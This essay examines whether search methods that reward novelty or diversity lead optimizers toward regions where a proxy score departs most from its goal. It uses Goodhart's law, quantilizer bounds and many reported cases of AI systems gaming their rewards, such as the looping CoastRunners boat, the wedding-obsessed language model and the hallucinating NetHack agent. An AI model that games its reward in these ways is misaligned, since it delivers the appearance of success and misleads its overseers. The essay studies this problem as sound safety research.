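# Does diversity-driven search reach the regions where a proxy departs most from its goal?

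## Proxies, extreme scores and searches that reward difference

A search algorithm generates candidate solutions, measures each one, and uses the measurements to choose which candidates to vary next. Evolutionary algorithms, which copy and mutate the better members of a population, work this way. So does reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts in an environment) adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most of these methods pursue a single score. Because a search that follows only the score often gets stuck, some methods also reward candidates for differing from earlier ones, and some reward only that difference. The score is usually a proxy for a goal that is harder to measure, and it can be wrong. The question is whether a search that rewards difference tends to end up where the score is most wrong.

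*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats and that the points for hitting targets along the course are secondary. The researchers used the in-game points as the agent's only reward, assuming that a high score would reflect a finished race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them each time they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. A search can therefore go wrong in this way without any push towards novelty, though it is disputed whether such a push makes the problem worse.

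### Goal, proxy, gap and exploit

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use G for the goal, which assigns to every possible state s the value the designer truly places on it. The designer does not know G well enough to act on it, so they use a proxy, M, which also assigns a number to every state. In a search, s is a candidate solution and M is the score the algorithm computes.

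The gap is a solution's proxy score minus its goal value, M(s) − G(s), with both on the same scale. Points and finishing places have no common unit, but one way to compare them is to convert each score to the finishing place that usually goes with it. The lagoon agent's points would then correspond to an excellent race, and the gap would be the difference between that and its actual race, which was a failure. An exploit is a solution that scores high on the proxy through a flaw in the proxy while serving the goal badly. A large gap is not enough to show an exploit, because luck or noisy measurement can also inflate a score.

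Designers usually have a reason for choosing a proxy. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is "Ascension", which means retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect Ascension, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore train agents on the game score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

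### Extremal and regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The causal mechanism involves an intervention on the proxy, and the adversarial mechanism involves a second party with its own aims. The other two require only selection on an imperfect score and are the two relevant to search.

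Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy fails because selection has moved into a region where the proxy's observed relation to the goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Among ordinary people, height and ability go together, and height directly helps. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 2.72 metres (8 feet 11 inches) because of a pituitary disorder which, unlike the usual causes of height, also disabled him. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play at all.

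A designer observes the correlation between proxy and goal in a base distribution, the ordinary spread of solutions. Extremely high proxy scores are rare there, so, as Garrabrant points out, they can coincide with low goal values without disturbing the overall correlation. A few people as tall as Robert Wadlow barely change the statistics of a population of millions, and a designer who checks the proxy against ordinary cases will find it sound.

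Garrabrant's definition concerns the proxy tail, the solutions with extreme proxy scores. A search that rewards difference aims at unusual solutions, and a solution can be very unusual without having an extreme proxy score. For example, a person of average height with a very rare blood type is unusual, but nobody who selects on height will pick that person for their blood type.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. They name the first model insufficiency: the proxy is a simplified model of the goal, roughly accurate in the region where somebody fitted it and poor elsewhere. They write it as

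M = G(s) + G′(s),

where G′ is the error that the simplification leaves (it is not a derivative). The gap is then simply G′(s). Suppose the true value of some design parameter s is s − 0.01s³, and an engineer who has only seen values of s between 0 and 1 settles on M = s. At s = 1 the gap is 0.01, too small to notice. At s = 10 the proxy reads 10, the goal value is 0 and the gap is 10. Past about s = 5.8 every further gain on the proxy lowers the goal. This matches the case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe from machine learning, in which a low-degree polynomial fits well because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and selection then moves to where those terms are large.

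The second kind is a change in regime. Here the observed relation may be exactly right as far as it goes, but a different one holds beyond some boundary:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

With x = 0, y = −8 and a = 10, a score of 10 is worth 10 and a score of 11 is worth 3. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, so the relation between measured speed and damage changes at the top of its range. Here the proxy understates the damage, but a break can also make a proxy overstate its goal, and exploits come from breaks in which y falls well below x.

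These two simple models have different consequences for diversity. In the first, the error depends on the solution, so a search that leaves the familiar region for any reason may encounter it, even at a middling score. In the second, the break occurs at M = a, so a search crosses it only by scoring above a. Real changes of regime need not occur at a single threshold, and Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition allows the relation to differ between regions more generally. Still, it is easier to argue from model insufficiency than from a score threshold that novelty leads to proxy failure.

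Regressional Goodhart is milder and always present. In its model, the proxy score M is the goal value G plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's goal value usually falls short of its score. In the basketball example, Garrabrant puts the best player at only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. If goal values and noise are both normal with mean zero and equal variance, half of any score is noise on average, so a solution that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected goal value of 3. The gap widens as the score rises, but the expected goal value rises too, so the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice, though heavy-tailed errors can undo this. Under extremal Goodhart, a higher score can bring a lower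 goal value. Besides Wadlow, Garrabrant gives an abstract case in which a boundary cuts off a correlated normal distribution. A larger gap among high scorers is therefore poor evidence of extremal Goodhart, because noise alone would produce one.

### How the searches work

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, presented novelty search as an answer to deception, their term for a score that steers a search into dead ends. One of their tests used a simulated robot in a maze. A fitness function (the term for the score in evolutionary computation) that rewards finishing near the exit will favour robots that drive into a cul-de-sac beside it, even though reaching the exit may require moving further away first.

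Deception is a different fault from the one in CoastRunners. In the maze, only a robot at the exit can get the top score, so the best solution scores highest, but pursuing higher scores does not reliably lead the search to it. Much of the enthusiasm for diversity rests on its success against deception. That success does not show how diversity-driven search behaves when the highest-scoring solution is not the best one.

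Novelty search begins with a choice by the designer: the behaviour descriptor, the few measured traits by which the algorithm judges whether two solutions differ. In the maze these were the coordinates of the robot's final position. The algorithm runs each candidate, records its descriptor, and finds its k nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. The candidate's novelty is the mean distance to those neighbours,

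ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours. A high ρ means that few others have behaved like it. The candidates with the highest ρ become parents, and their mutated offspring go through the same measurement. Any candidate whose ρ exceeds a fixed threshold enters the archive permanently, which keeps the search from collecting credit for the same behaviour again later. With a two-legged robot, the first few ways of falling over earn a reward, and once the archive covers those, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

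On the easier of two mazes, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations to reach the exit, while the same evolutionary method with the fitness function needed 56,334. On the harder maze, the fitness-driven version succeeded in three of 40 runs, compared with four for a version that selected parents at random.

Novelty search does not use the proxy to choose parents. Lehman and Stanley's program checks each candidate against the goal criterion only to know when to stop. A designer might instead let the search run and then take the highest-scoring candidate, which applies the proxy once, to everything the search found. Some descendants of the method use the proxy during the search. Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, treats the neglect of reward as a limitation, and his SERENE algorithm starts a local, reward-driven search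 wherever novelty search finds some reward.

A novelty search does not use the proxy, but it will still cover high proxy scores along with low ones if its descriptor is aligned with quality. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, call a descriptor aligned when finding new behaviours also tends to lead to higher fitness. Final position in a maze is strongly aligned, because each position has exactly one fitness value, nearby positions have similar values, and a robot population that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. The direction that a robot mostly faces during each fifth of its run is not aligned, and a search could produce every such pattern without solving the maze.

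Quality-diversity search brings back the score, but solutions compete only with similar ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the standard example, MAP-Elites, as follows:

1. The designer chooses a performance score and a few traits, for instance a robot's height and weight, and cuts the range of each trait into intervals. The result is a grid of cells.
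2. The algorithm generates a batch of random solutions, measures the score and traits of each, and places it in the matching cell. Where several land in one cell, only the highest scorer stays.
3. It picks a cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the occupant, or crosses it with another.
4. It measures the newcomer and finds its cell. If the cell is empty the newcomer moves in, however poor its score. If the cell has an occupant, the newcomer replaces it only by scoring higher.
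5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

When two solutions compete for a cell, the proxy decides which one stays. It has no influence on which cell supplies the parent, so a low-scoring solution in an unusual part of the grid reproduces as often as the top scorer. This is arguably a gentler use of the proxy, since a short, heavy robot never has to beat a tall, light one. It is also a more widespread use, because a grid of 50 by 50 cells holds up to 2,500 separate contests, each pushing the score upward among solutions of one kind. Mouret and Clune's early results suggested that the method often finds a solution with a higher performance score than algorithms that look for a single best one. If the designer then uses the top scorer of the whole map, the proxy is applied a second time, now to compare solutions from different cells.

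Exploration bonuses belong to reinforcement learning, where the agent receives reward step by step. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replace the task reward eₜ at time t with the sum eₜ + iₜ, where the bonus iₜ is larger in unfamiliar states. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the common form with an adjustable weight β:

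rₜ = eₜ + β · iₜ.

When an environment has few enough states to count, a common bonus is one over the square root of the number of visits, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting fails in a video game, where almost every screen is new. Random Network Distillation instead uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The copying error serves as the bonus because it shrinks on states like those the agent has already visited. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that how fast the error shrinks is uncertain, and newer methods such as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) try to tie the bonus more closely to visit counts.

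Here the proxy is the task reward eₜ, which is present at every step. Early on, a large bonus can outweigh it. As states become familiar and the bonus fades, the agent increasingly maximises the proxy alone, across the states that the bonus led it to discover.

An agent can also exploit a novelty bonus. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent on the game Pokémon Red with a bonus for screens unlike any in a stored set. The agent left its starting room, as he had hoped, but then settled in a spot where animated water, flowers and moving characters changed the picture constantly, which kept earning it the bonus. Raising the novelty threshold fixed this. Because the agent exploited the bonus and not the task reward, the episode does not bear on whether diversity leads to proxy failures, though a careless count of exploits might include it.

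### Kind, rate and severity

The question of whether diversity "makes exploitation worse" covers the kind, rate and severity of exploits. An exploit's kind is the flaw it uses and the behaviour that exploits that flaw. The rate is the share of runs that keep at least one exploit, given a fixed budget of evaluations. Severity is the size of the gap between proxy and goal at the solution that somebody finally keeps or uses.

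*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes an episode that illustrates how the kind, severity and rate of exploits can change separately. The researcher Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally evolution produced a tall, static tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures were long poles with a heavy head that kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled over, lifting the lowest block far into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, though they did not jump. The kind of exploit had changed and its severity had apparently grown, but the account gives no figures for calculating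 a rate. Krcah changed the proxy rather than the search method, but changing the search method could equally affect one of these without affecting the others.

Comparisons of exploit rates should account for how many solutions each run returns. A fitness-driven search typically returns one, whereas MAP-Elites returns a full map of them, and an exploit in any cell counts towards its rate. That exploit adds nothing to severity if nobody uses the cell.

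There are three competing views. The first is that rewarding difference leads a search into rare regions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, which makes exploits both more frequent and more severe. The second is that diversity changes only the kind of exploit found, because a search that optimizes a flawed proxy will find its flaws one way or another. The third is that diversity limits the damage, because a search that keeps many different solutions depends less on the highest-scoring one.

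## The case that diversity leads search to where the proxy fails

The view that diversity makes exploits both more frequent and more severe rests on four premises:

1. Pressure for diversity makes a search sample rare behaviours far more often than the base distribution does. This needs a descriptor that separates the rare behaviours from the common ones, and a budget large enough for the search to reach them.
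2. The designer checked the proxy only on ordinary solutions. This needs the checks to have come from the base distribution, with nobody deliberately looking for odd cases.
3. The proxy's errors are larger where nobody checked it. Some of those errors must also be overstatements, since a solution that the proxy undervalues is not an exploit.
4. Something later selects on the proxy among the solutions the search found. This needs the flawed solutions to score high enough to win, and a rare solution need not be a high-scoring one.

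If all four hold, the search collects solutions that the proxy scores wrongly, and the later selection picks out those it scores too highly. The argument applies only to exploits that ordinary sampling rarely finds. An agent in NetHack, for example, came to kill monsters over and over in the early levels without any push towards novelty.

### Why novelty search evens out the sampling

Searches of this kind mutate a genotype, the set of numbers that specifies a solution, such as the weights of the neural network that controls a robot. The designer cares about the resulting behaviour, and many genotypes produce similar behaviour. *AI-GAs* (2019) points out that a nearly infinite number of weight settings make a robot fall over immediately. Random weights will therefore produce mostly falls, and will rarely produce a behaviour that requires one of a few settings.

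Novelty search works against this concentration because it gives high scores to candidates with few neighbours. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, noted that this favours candidates from sparse regions and so pushes evolution to explore behaviour space uniformly. Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023), in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization*, proved that novelty search is a special case of moving downhill on a kernel density estimate, which is a smooth map of crowding made by replacing each known point with a small bump and adding up the bumps.

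Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, make the stronger claim that in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviour space. They reason that an individual's novelty score changes between generations because it depends on what else the search has found. A region that scores well now will stop scoring well once the population has moved there, so no region stays favoured for long. They consider uniform sampling of behaviours useful because a program can sample genotypes directly but not behaviours, and the relation between the two is complex. They checked that their model was consistent with one classical novelty search experiment.

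A year later, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, measured evenness in three settings: a toy problem in which a formula turns two numbers into one outcome, a hard maze, and a two-jointed robot arm that pushes a ball. They mainly wanted to know whether novelty search produces individuals whose offspring behave in many different ways. For the maze and the arm, they divided the space of final positions into 2,500 cells and generated 5,000 extra mutated offspring per individual. They recorded what share of the cells the offspring reached and how evenly the offspring were spread across those cells.

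Experiments compared two versions of novelty search with a search for fitness, a search that chose parents at random, and a search that rewarded distance beyond the region already explored. Over 20 runs of 1,000 generations in the maze and arm tasks, the novelty search populations covered more cells than the others, and covered them more evenly. The search that rewarded distance went to the borders of the space and stayed there, so novelty search does not simply move toward extremes.

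A further test supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers replaced the population with random individuals partway through and froze the set of earlier solutions used to calculate novelty. Coverage and evenness dropped and stayed low. When they replaced the population but let the set keep updating, both recovered quickly.

This is good evidence that novelty search samples more evenly than other evolutionary searches. It is weaker evidence for the premise, which compares novelty search with the base distribution. The random search used for comparison chose parents at random from an evolving population instead of drawing fresh solutions each time. The evenness measure also ignores cells that no offspring reached, so offspring spread evenly over a tenth of the space would score perfectly, though the separate coverage figure rules that out here. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations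 in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) reports an independent comparison in which fitness-based evolution explored a narrow region of behaviour space, while every variant of novelty search explored more uniformly. That comparison is also with another evolutionary search, not with the base distribution.

A direct comparison with random sampling is less favourable. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared an archive built by novelty search with one built from randomly sampled controllers, clustering each and counting the distinct group behaviours. On average, novelty search did only slightly better. When ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, supplied the descriptor, random sampling always did better. The paper suggests that novelty search may have filled more of the clusters with uninteresting behaviours.

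This result is probably stronger evidence against the descriptors than against the mechanism. A search can spread evenly over differences that do not matter, and Gomes and colleagues had warned that an overly detailed descriptor can draw evolution into irrelevant regions. But the result means that people running novelty search cannot take the premise for granted.

### An exploit with a chance of one in a million

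Suppose that some region of behaviour consists entirely of exploits, and that an ordinary random solution falls in it with probability one in a million. A designer who draws 100,000 ordinary solutions expects 0.1 hits. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 percent. Now suppose that a descriptor divides behaviour space into 10,000 cells, that the exploit region fills exactly one of them, and that a search samples the cells evenly. Each evaluation now lands in the exploit cell with probability one in 10,000. The same budget gives ten expected hits, and the chance of missing the cell altogether is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. Discovery has gone from unlikely to nearly certain, although the proxy and the exploit are the same as before.

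The example depends on the descriptor giving the exploit its own cell. Suppose instead that a robot exploits a fault in the physics simulator but finishes in an ordinary place, and that the descriptor records only where it finishes. The robot then shares a cell with many others that don't exploit the fault. If that cell has a base probability of one in 10,000, sampling the cells evenly reaches it exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. The chance of finding the exploit is still one in a million per sample, unless the search also changes the mix of solutions within the cell.

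The number of cells matters too. Dividing each of six traits into ten intervals makes a million cells. If the exploit still fills only one, sampling the cells evenly reaches it no more often than ordinary sampling does. *Desperately Searching for Something* (Bowman and Grindrod, 2022) shows how quickly coverage thins as dimensions are added. Bowman and Grindrod grew archives by mutating a randomly chosen member and keeping the result if it was far enough from every stored point. Treated as small balls, the stored points filled about 43 percent of the available volume in two dimensions and 0.5 percent in six. The best possible packing in six dimensions fills 37 percent.

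Real archives also sample unevenly, because the search creates new solutions by mutating existing ones, and small mutations mostly lead to nearby behaviours. Suppose the exploit cell can be reached only from one neighbouring cell, and only one mutation in a hundred from there reaches it. MAP-Elites picks parent cells at random, so once all 10,000 cells are full, it picks that neighbour about ten times in 100,000 evaluations. That gives 0.1 expected hits, the same as ordinary sampling. More routes into the cell, or a higher chance of success per mutation, would restore some of the advantage.

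Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, studied this problem in a simple behaviour space, a spiral in the plane. Mutations moved a solution along the curve, while the novelty score used straight-line distance. Near the centre the arms of the spiral lie close together, so solutions there look crowded even when they are far apart along the curve. The usual way of encoding a position also made mutations drift outwards.

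Novelty search without an archive got stuck near the outer edge. It covered the whole spiral only when the researchers corrected both the distance measure and the mutations, which is impractical in real problems. An unlimited archive eventually removed the bias by filling the outer arms until the centre looked novel again. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 members did not succeed within 1,000 generations, and reliable success required more than 1,000 members. Drawing parents from a grid archive, as MAP-Elites does, was also too slow, because the search could turn back towards the centre only by picking one particular cell as a parent.

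Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that a spiral is a special case, since it has only one path between any two points. Their results still show that, even if sampling eventually becomes uniform, the search favours some regions before then because of geometry. This bias matters because a designer has a fixed budget, and an exploit may lie in a favoured region or a neglected one.

Fragile behaviours raise another difficulty, which Doncieux and colleagues discuss. Novelty search relies on offspring that behave very differently from their parents and still work. In earlier experiments by other researchers, with two-legged walking and with mazes that had narrow corridors, it scored worse than fitness-driven search on a measure of how well it produced such offspring. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that most mutations there led to a fall or a crash. An exploit that depends on precise timing could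 be hard to reach for the same reason. Doncieux and colleagues think MAP-Elites may avoid the problem, since it keeps each solution until it finds a better one of the same kind.

The premise therefore holds, but more weakly than the uniform-sampling claim suggests. Diversity pressure moves search effort away from common behaviours, sometimes by a large factor. How much of that effort reaches a given rare exploit depends on the descriptor, the budget and the routes that lead to it.

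### What the designer's checks leave open

Checking ordinary solutions reveals very little about rare ones. If one solution in a million contains an exploit, a designer who inspects 1,000 random solutions has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it, and one who inspects a million would still miss it about 37 percent of the time.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formalizes this situation. Carey treats the designer as a teacher who supplies a proxy and demonstrations of the task. A good teacher may leave things out of the proxy but will not keep making the same mistakes in the demonstrations. In the terms used here, Carey's condition is that the average gap over the demonstrations is at most k. Rare cases can still have large gaps. If the gap is never negative and k is 0.001, a solution with a base probability of one in a million can have a gap of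 1,000.

There are two reasons to expect a proxy's errors to be larger where nobody looked. Designers soon notice and fix a proxy that overrates a common behaviour, so the errors that survive tend to be in places the checks did not reach. A proxy fitted on a narrow range of cases can also go wrong far outside that range, as in the polynomial example. Neither reason applies to every proxy. A test of whether a robot is standing at the exit of a maze works just as well on a robot that took a bizarre route. The premise is plausible for proxies that stand in for something complicated, but it needs to be argued case by case.

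A designer can also make the second premise false by deliberately checking unusual solutions. An archive sorted by behaviour makes that easier, provided someone inspects it before using the scores.

### The density-ratio bound

The one-in-a-million example is an instance of a more general result that motivates quantilizers, a proposal for making optimization safer. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced them in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the solutions in a base distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top 10 percent. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among solutions the base distribution contains.

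Let D(s) be the base probability of a solution s, S(s) the probability that a new method produces it, and h(s) the harm it does, which is never negative. For the present purpose, h can be the gap wherever the proxy overrates a solution, and zero elsewhere. The expected harm under the new method is

Σ S(s)·h(s) = Σ [S(s)/D(s)]·D(s)·h(s) ≤ R · Σ D(s)·h(s),

where R is the largest value that the ratio S(s)/D(s) takes anywhere. The last sum is the expected harm under the base distribution. So a new method can multiply the base harm by at most R.

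For a quantilizer, R is at most 1/q, because restricting the choice to a fraction q of the probability multiplies the probability of each remaining option by 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The designer sets this limit by choosing q and doesn't need to know where the proxy's errors are.

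A search that samples N cells evenly gives each of them probability 1/N. The ratio for a cell with base probability p is therefore 1/(N·p), which grows as p shrinks. With 10,000 cells it takes these values:

| Base probability of the cell | Probability under even sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
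| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |

Sampling evenly across cells reduces the share of common behaviours and raises the share of rare ones, by a factor that depends only on how rare they were. For the exploit in the example the factor is 100, which is why the expected hits rose from 0.1 to ten. A 0.01-quantilizer can also multiply a solution's probability by at most 100. That limit applies to every solution, whereas the limit for even sampling depends on the rarest cell the search can reach, and usually nobody knows how rare that is. In MIRI's account, a quantilizer is safer because it is unlikely to adopt strategies that are bizarre relative to its base distribution. Novelty search, by contrast, rewards solutions for being unlike those it has already found.

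The bound is a worst case. If all the harm came from a behaviour that makes up half of the base distribution, sampling behaviours evenly would cut the harm by a factor of 5,000. Harm approaches the bound only if it is concentrated where the ratio is largest, as it would be under the premise that errors are larger in unchecked regions. Carey restates two of Taylor's results that explain why a cautious designer might assume the worst case anyway. First, for any method that stays within the base distribution, some pattern of hidden harm is consistent with the demonstrations and does as much damage as the bound allows. Second, if a method gives any probability to something the base distribution never produces, as a search for new behaviours sometimes will, the harm has no bound.

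These guarantees require a limit on how far the proxy can underrate a solution. Without one, the proxy could greatly overrate some ordinary solutions and still have a small average error, because large underratings of others could cancel the overratings.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the goal was to keep moving forward without falling. In all three, a learning agent that maximized the proxy scored high on it and did badly at the real task. Quantilizers trained on human play did better at the real task than the maximizer each time, but only one, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. The results fit the idea that the proxy departs most from the goal outside ordinary behaviour, but they do not isolate the effect of diversity, because the maximizers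 left ordinary behaviour to raise their proxy scores.

### Selection after the search

Sampling an exploit does damage only if someone then keeps it for its score. Novelty search ignores the score, but Doncieux and colleagues say that such searches in evolutionary robotics are usually meant to generate diverse individuals from which the most relevant can then be selected, either by performance or to promote exploration. In quality-diversity search, an exploit will have replaced any lower-scoring genuine solution in its cell before anyone selects from the results.

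Selection can greatly increase the effect of sampling. If a designer draws n solutions independently and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a particular solution is at most n times its chance on a single draw. For 100,000 ordinary draws and the one-in-a-million exploit, that chance is at most 10 percent, whatever the exploit's score. Under even sampling, the same calculation gives a bound of 10, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The designer will then almost certainly choose the exploit if it outscores everything else.

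But the density-ratio bound also counts against ordinary optimization. If a fitness-driven search ended every run in the same one-in-a-million region, the ratio there would be a million, far above the ratio of 100 that comes from sampling evenly. The case against diversity is therefore strongest for exploits that a fitness-driven search would miss because no path of rising scores leads to them. Novelty search can pass through low-scoring regions to reach such an exploit, just as it does to reach the exit of a deceptive maze.

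## The case that diversity changes which exploits are found, not how many or how bad

Exploits that a fitness-driven search would miss may be uncommon. In CoastRunners and NetHack, agents found a flaw just by pursuing the score. On the second view, this is usually what happens, and rewarding diversity changes only which flaw a search finds.

There are three arguments that diversity changes which exploits are found, but not how many or how bad. Ordinary optimizers may already exploit almost every proxy that has a loophole, so diversity could barely increase the share that get exploited. Ordinary optimizers may also be able to reach the same unusual solutions as a diversity-driven search. And a search that divides its computation among many kinds of solution may improve each kind less, which would offset whatever it gains from exploring more widely.

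### Saturation

If a fitness-driven search ends in an exploit in 98 of 100 runs, extra exploration can add at most two more such runs. If a reward for difference gave every run an independent 50 percent chance of finding another exploit, the rate would rise from 98 to 99 percent (1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99). The same addition would raise a starting rate of 10 percent to 55 percent.

The rate of exploitation is likely to be near its ceiling when the proxy rises steadily towards a loophole. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a reconfigurable board without capacitors. The fitness function rewarded any measurable signal, even noise, to give the search an easy place to start. It then rewarded a frequency close to 25 kHz, then a steady rhythm. Evolution produced a radio receiver that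 amplified waves from nearby computers, which were stable enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to earn a near-perfect score. Because amplified noise already earned partial credit, selection could improve such circuits gradually.

Repairing a proxy often replaces one exploit with another. In a combat task based on the game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again. In experiments without this reward, agents ran out of the area where the simulator let them control their units, and the game's own, fairly competent program took over and fought for them. The accounts mention no reward for novelty in either case.

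Dharna and colleagues also argue that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm, because different algorithms have found similar exploits. They give two pairs of examples:

- Sims bred simulated creatures for horizontal speed in 1994 and got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes in another simulator.
- MAP-Elites produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and moved without its feet touching the ground. PPGA, an algorithm based on novelty search, produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips.

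These examples support the claim that exploits recur, but neither pair compares a search that rewards difference with one that does not. Sims's evolution and the later reinforcement learning both optimized a score, while MAP-Elites and PPGA both reward variety. The humanoid's descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, so PPGA was set up to look for gaits with almost no foot contact. The researchers had also removed the rule that ended a run when the robot's torso dropped too low. A collection of anecdotes also leaves out runs where nothing went wrong, so it cannot show that the rate is close to 100 percent.

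#### The wedding parties

A language model at OpenAI failed in an extreme way without any pressure for diversity. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) relays the account of Paul Christiano, who worked there at the time. His team was training a GPT model to write text that scored high on a reward model, a second network that stands in for human judges. This one scored how positive the text was, and the team accidentally optimized against it too hard. The model's stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

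Christiano's explanation, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, is that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then get the highest score however the story began. The reward model scored each text on its own, so the hundredth wedding could score as high as the first. A novelty bonus would presumably have added births and reunions to the weddings. If the reward model overrated those too, the exploits would have become more varied but no more common.

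*Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a similar failure in a model that OpenAI trained to write summaries. After too much optimization against its reward model, its summaries followed one template, which included misspellings.

The wedding story is second-hand and comes without figures, and the team tested only prompts from a fiction dataset. Almost every output was an exploit, but a single training run is weak evidence about the rate of exploits. The story is better evidence about their severity, because ordinary optimization was enough to produce a model that turned every story into a wedding and so lost most of its usefulness.

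#### Loopholes with no slope

The saturation argument works only if the proxy score rises as the search gets closer to the exploit. For example, a solution might be made of 20 switches, all off at the start, with an exploit that requires every switch to be on. The score rises along the way if it counts the switches that are on, but not if it stays at zero until all 20 are on.

A simple hill climber flips one random switch at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. MAP-Elites uses the number of switches that are on as its descriptor and mutates a solution by flipping one random switch. On average, they need this many evaluations to reach the exploit:

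| Method | Score rises with each switch | Score rises only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climber | 72 | 1.1 million |
| MAP-Elites | 1,100 | 1,100 |

With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the hill climber and MAP-Elites both almost always find the exploit when the score rises with each switch. When the score rises only at the end, the hill climber finds it in about 1 percent of runs and MAP-Elites in nearly all of them. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million and no rise in score leading to it is an example of the second case. MAP-Elites does well in that case because its descriptor happens to lead towards the exploit.

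Dharna and colleagues report a real exploit that earlier searches had missed. In one NetHack task, the agent has to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts, but without leaving the first level. The agent killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at each step. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

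Earlier algorithms tested on the same task had not found this trick, so the rate of finding it could still rise. The researchers speculated that their extra reward had led the agent to explore more deeply and see rarer parts of the game. Because that reward was for apparent progress rather than unfamiliarity, the case is only indirect evidence about exploration bonuses.

Even at saturation, when every run already ends in an exploit, a wider search could still find a more severe one, with a larger gap between the proxy and the goal.

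### Equivalent reach

If ordinary optimizers could reach isolated loopholes too, the second view would not need saturation. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, give some support for this. They solved deceptive problems without measuring or rewarding difference. They split one score into many and chose parents by lexicase selection, an existing method that works as follows:

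1. Put the separate scores in a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that do best on the first score.
3. Among those, keep only the ones that do best on the next score, and continue until one candidate or no further score remains. If several candidates are left, pick one at random.
4. Shuffle the scores again to choose the next parent.

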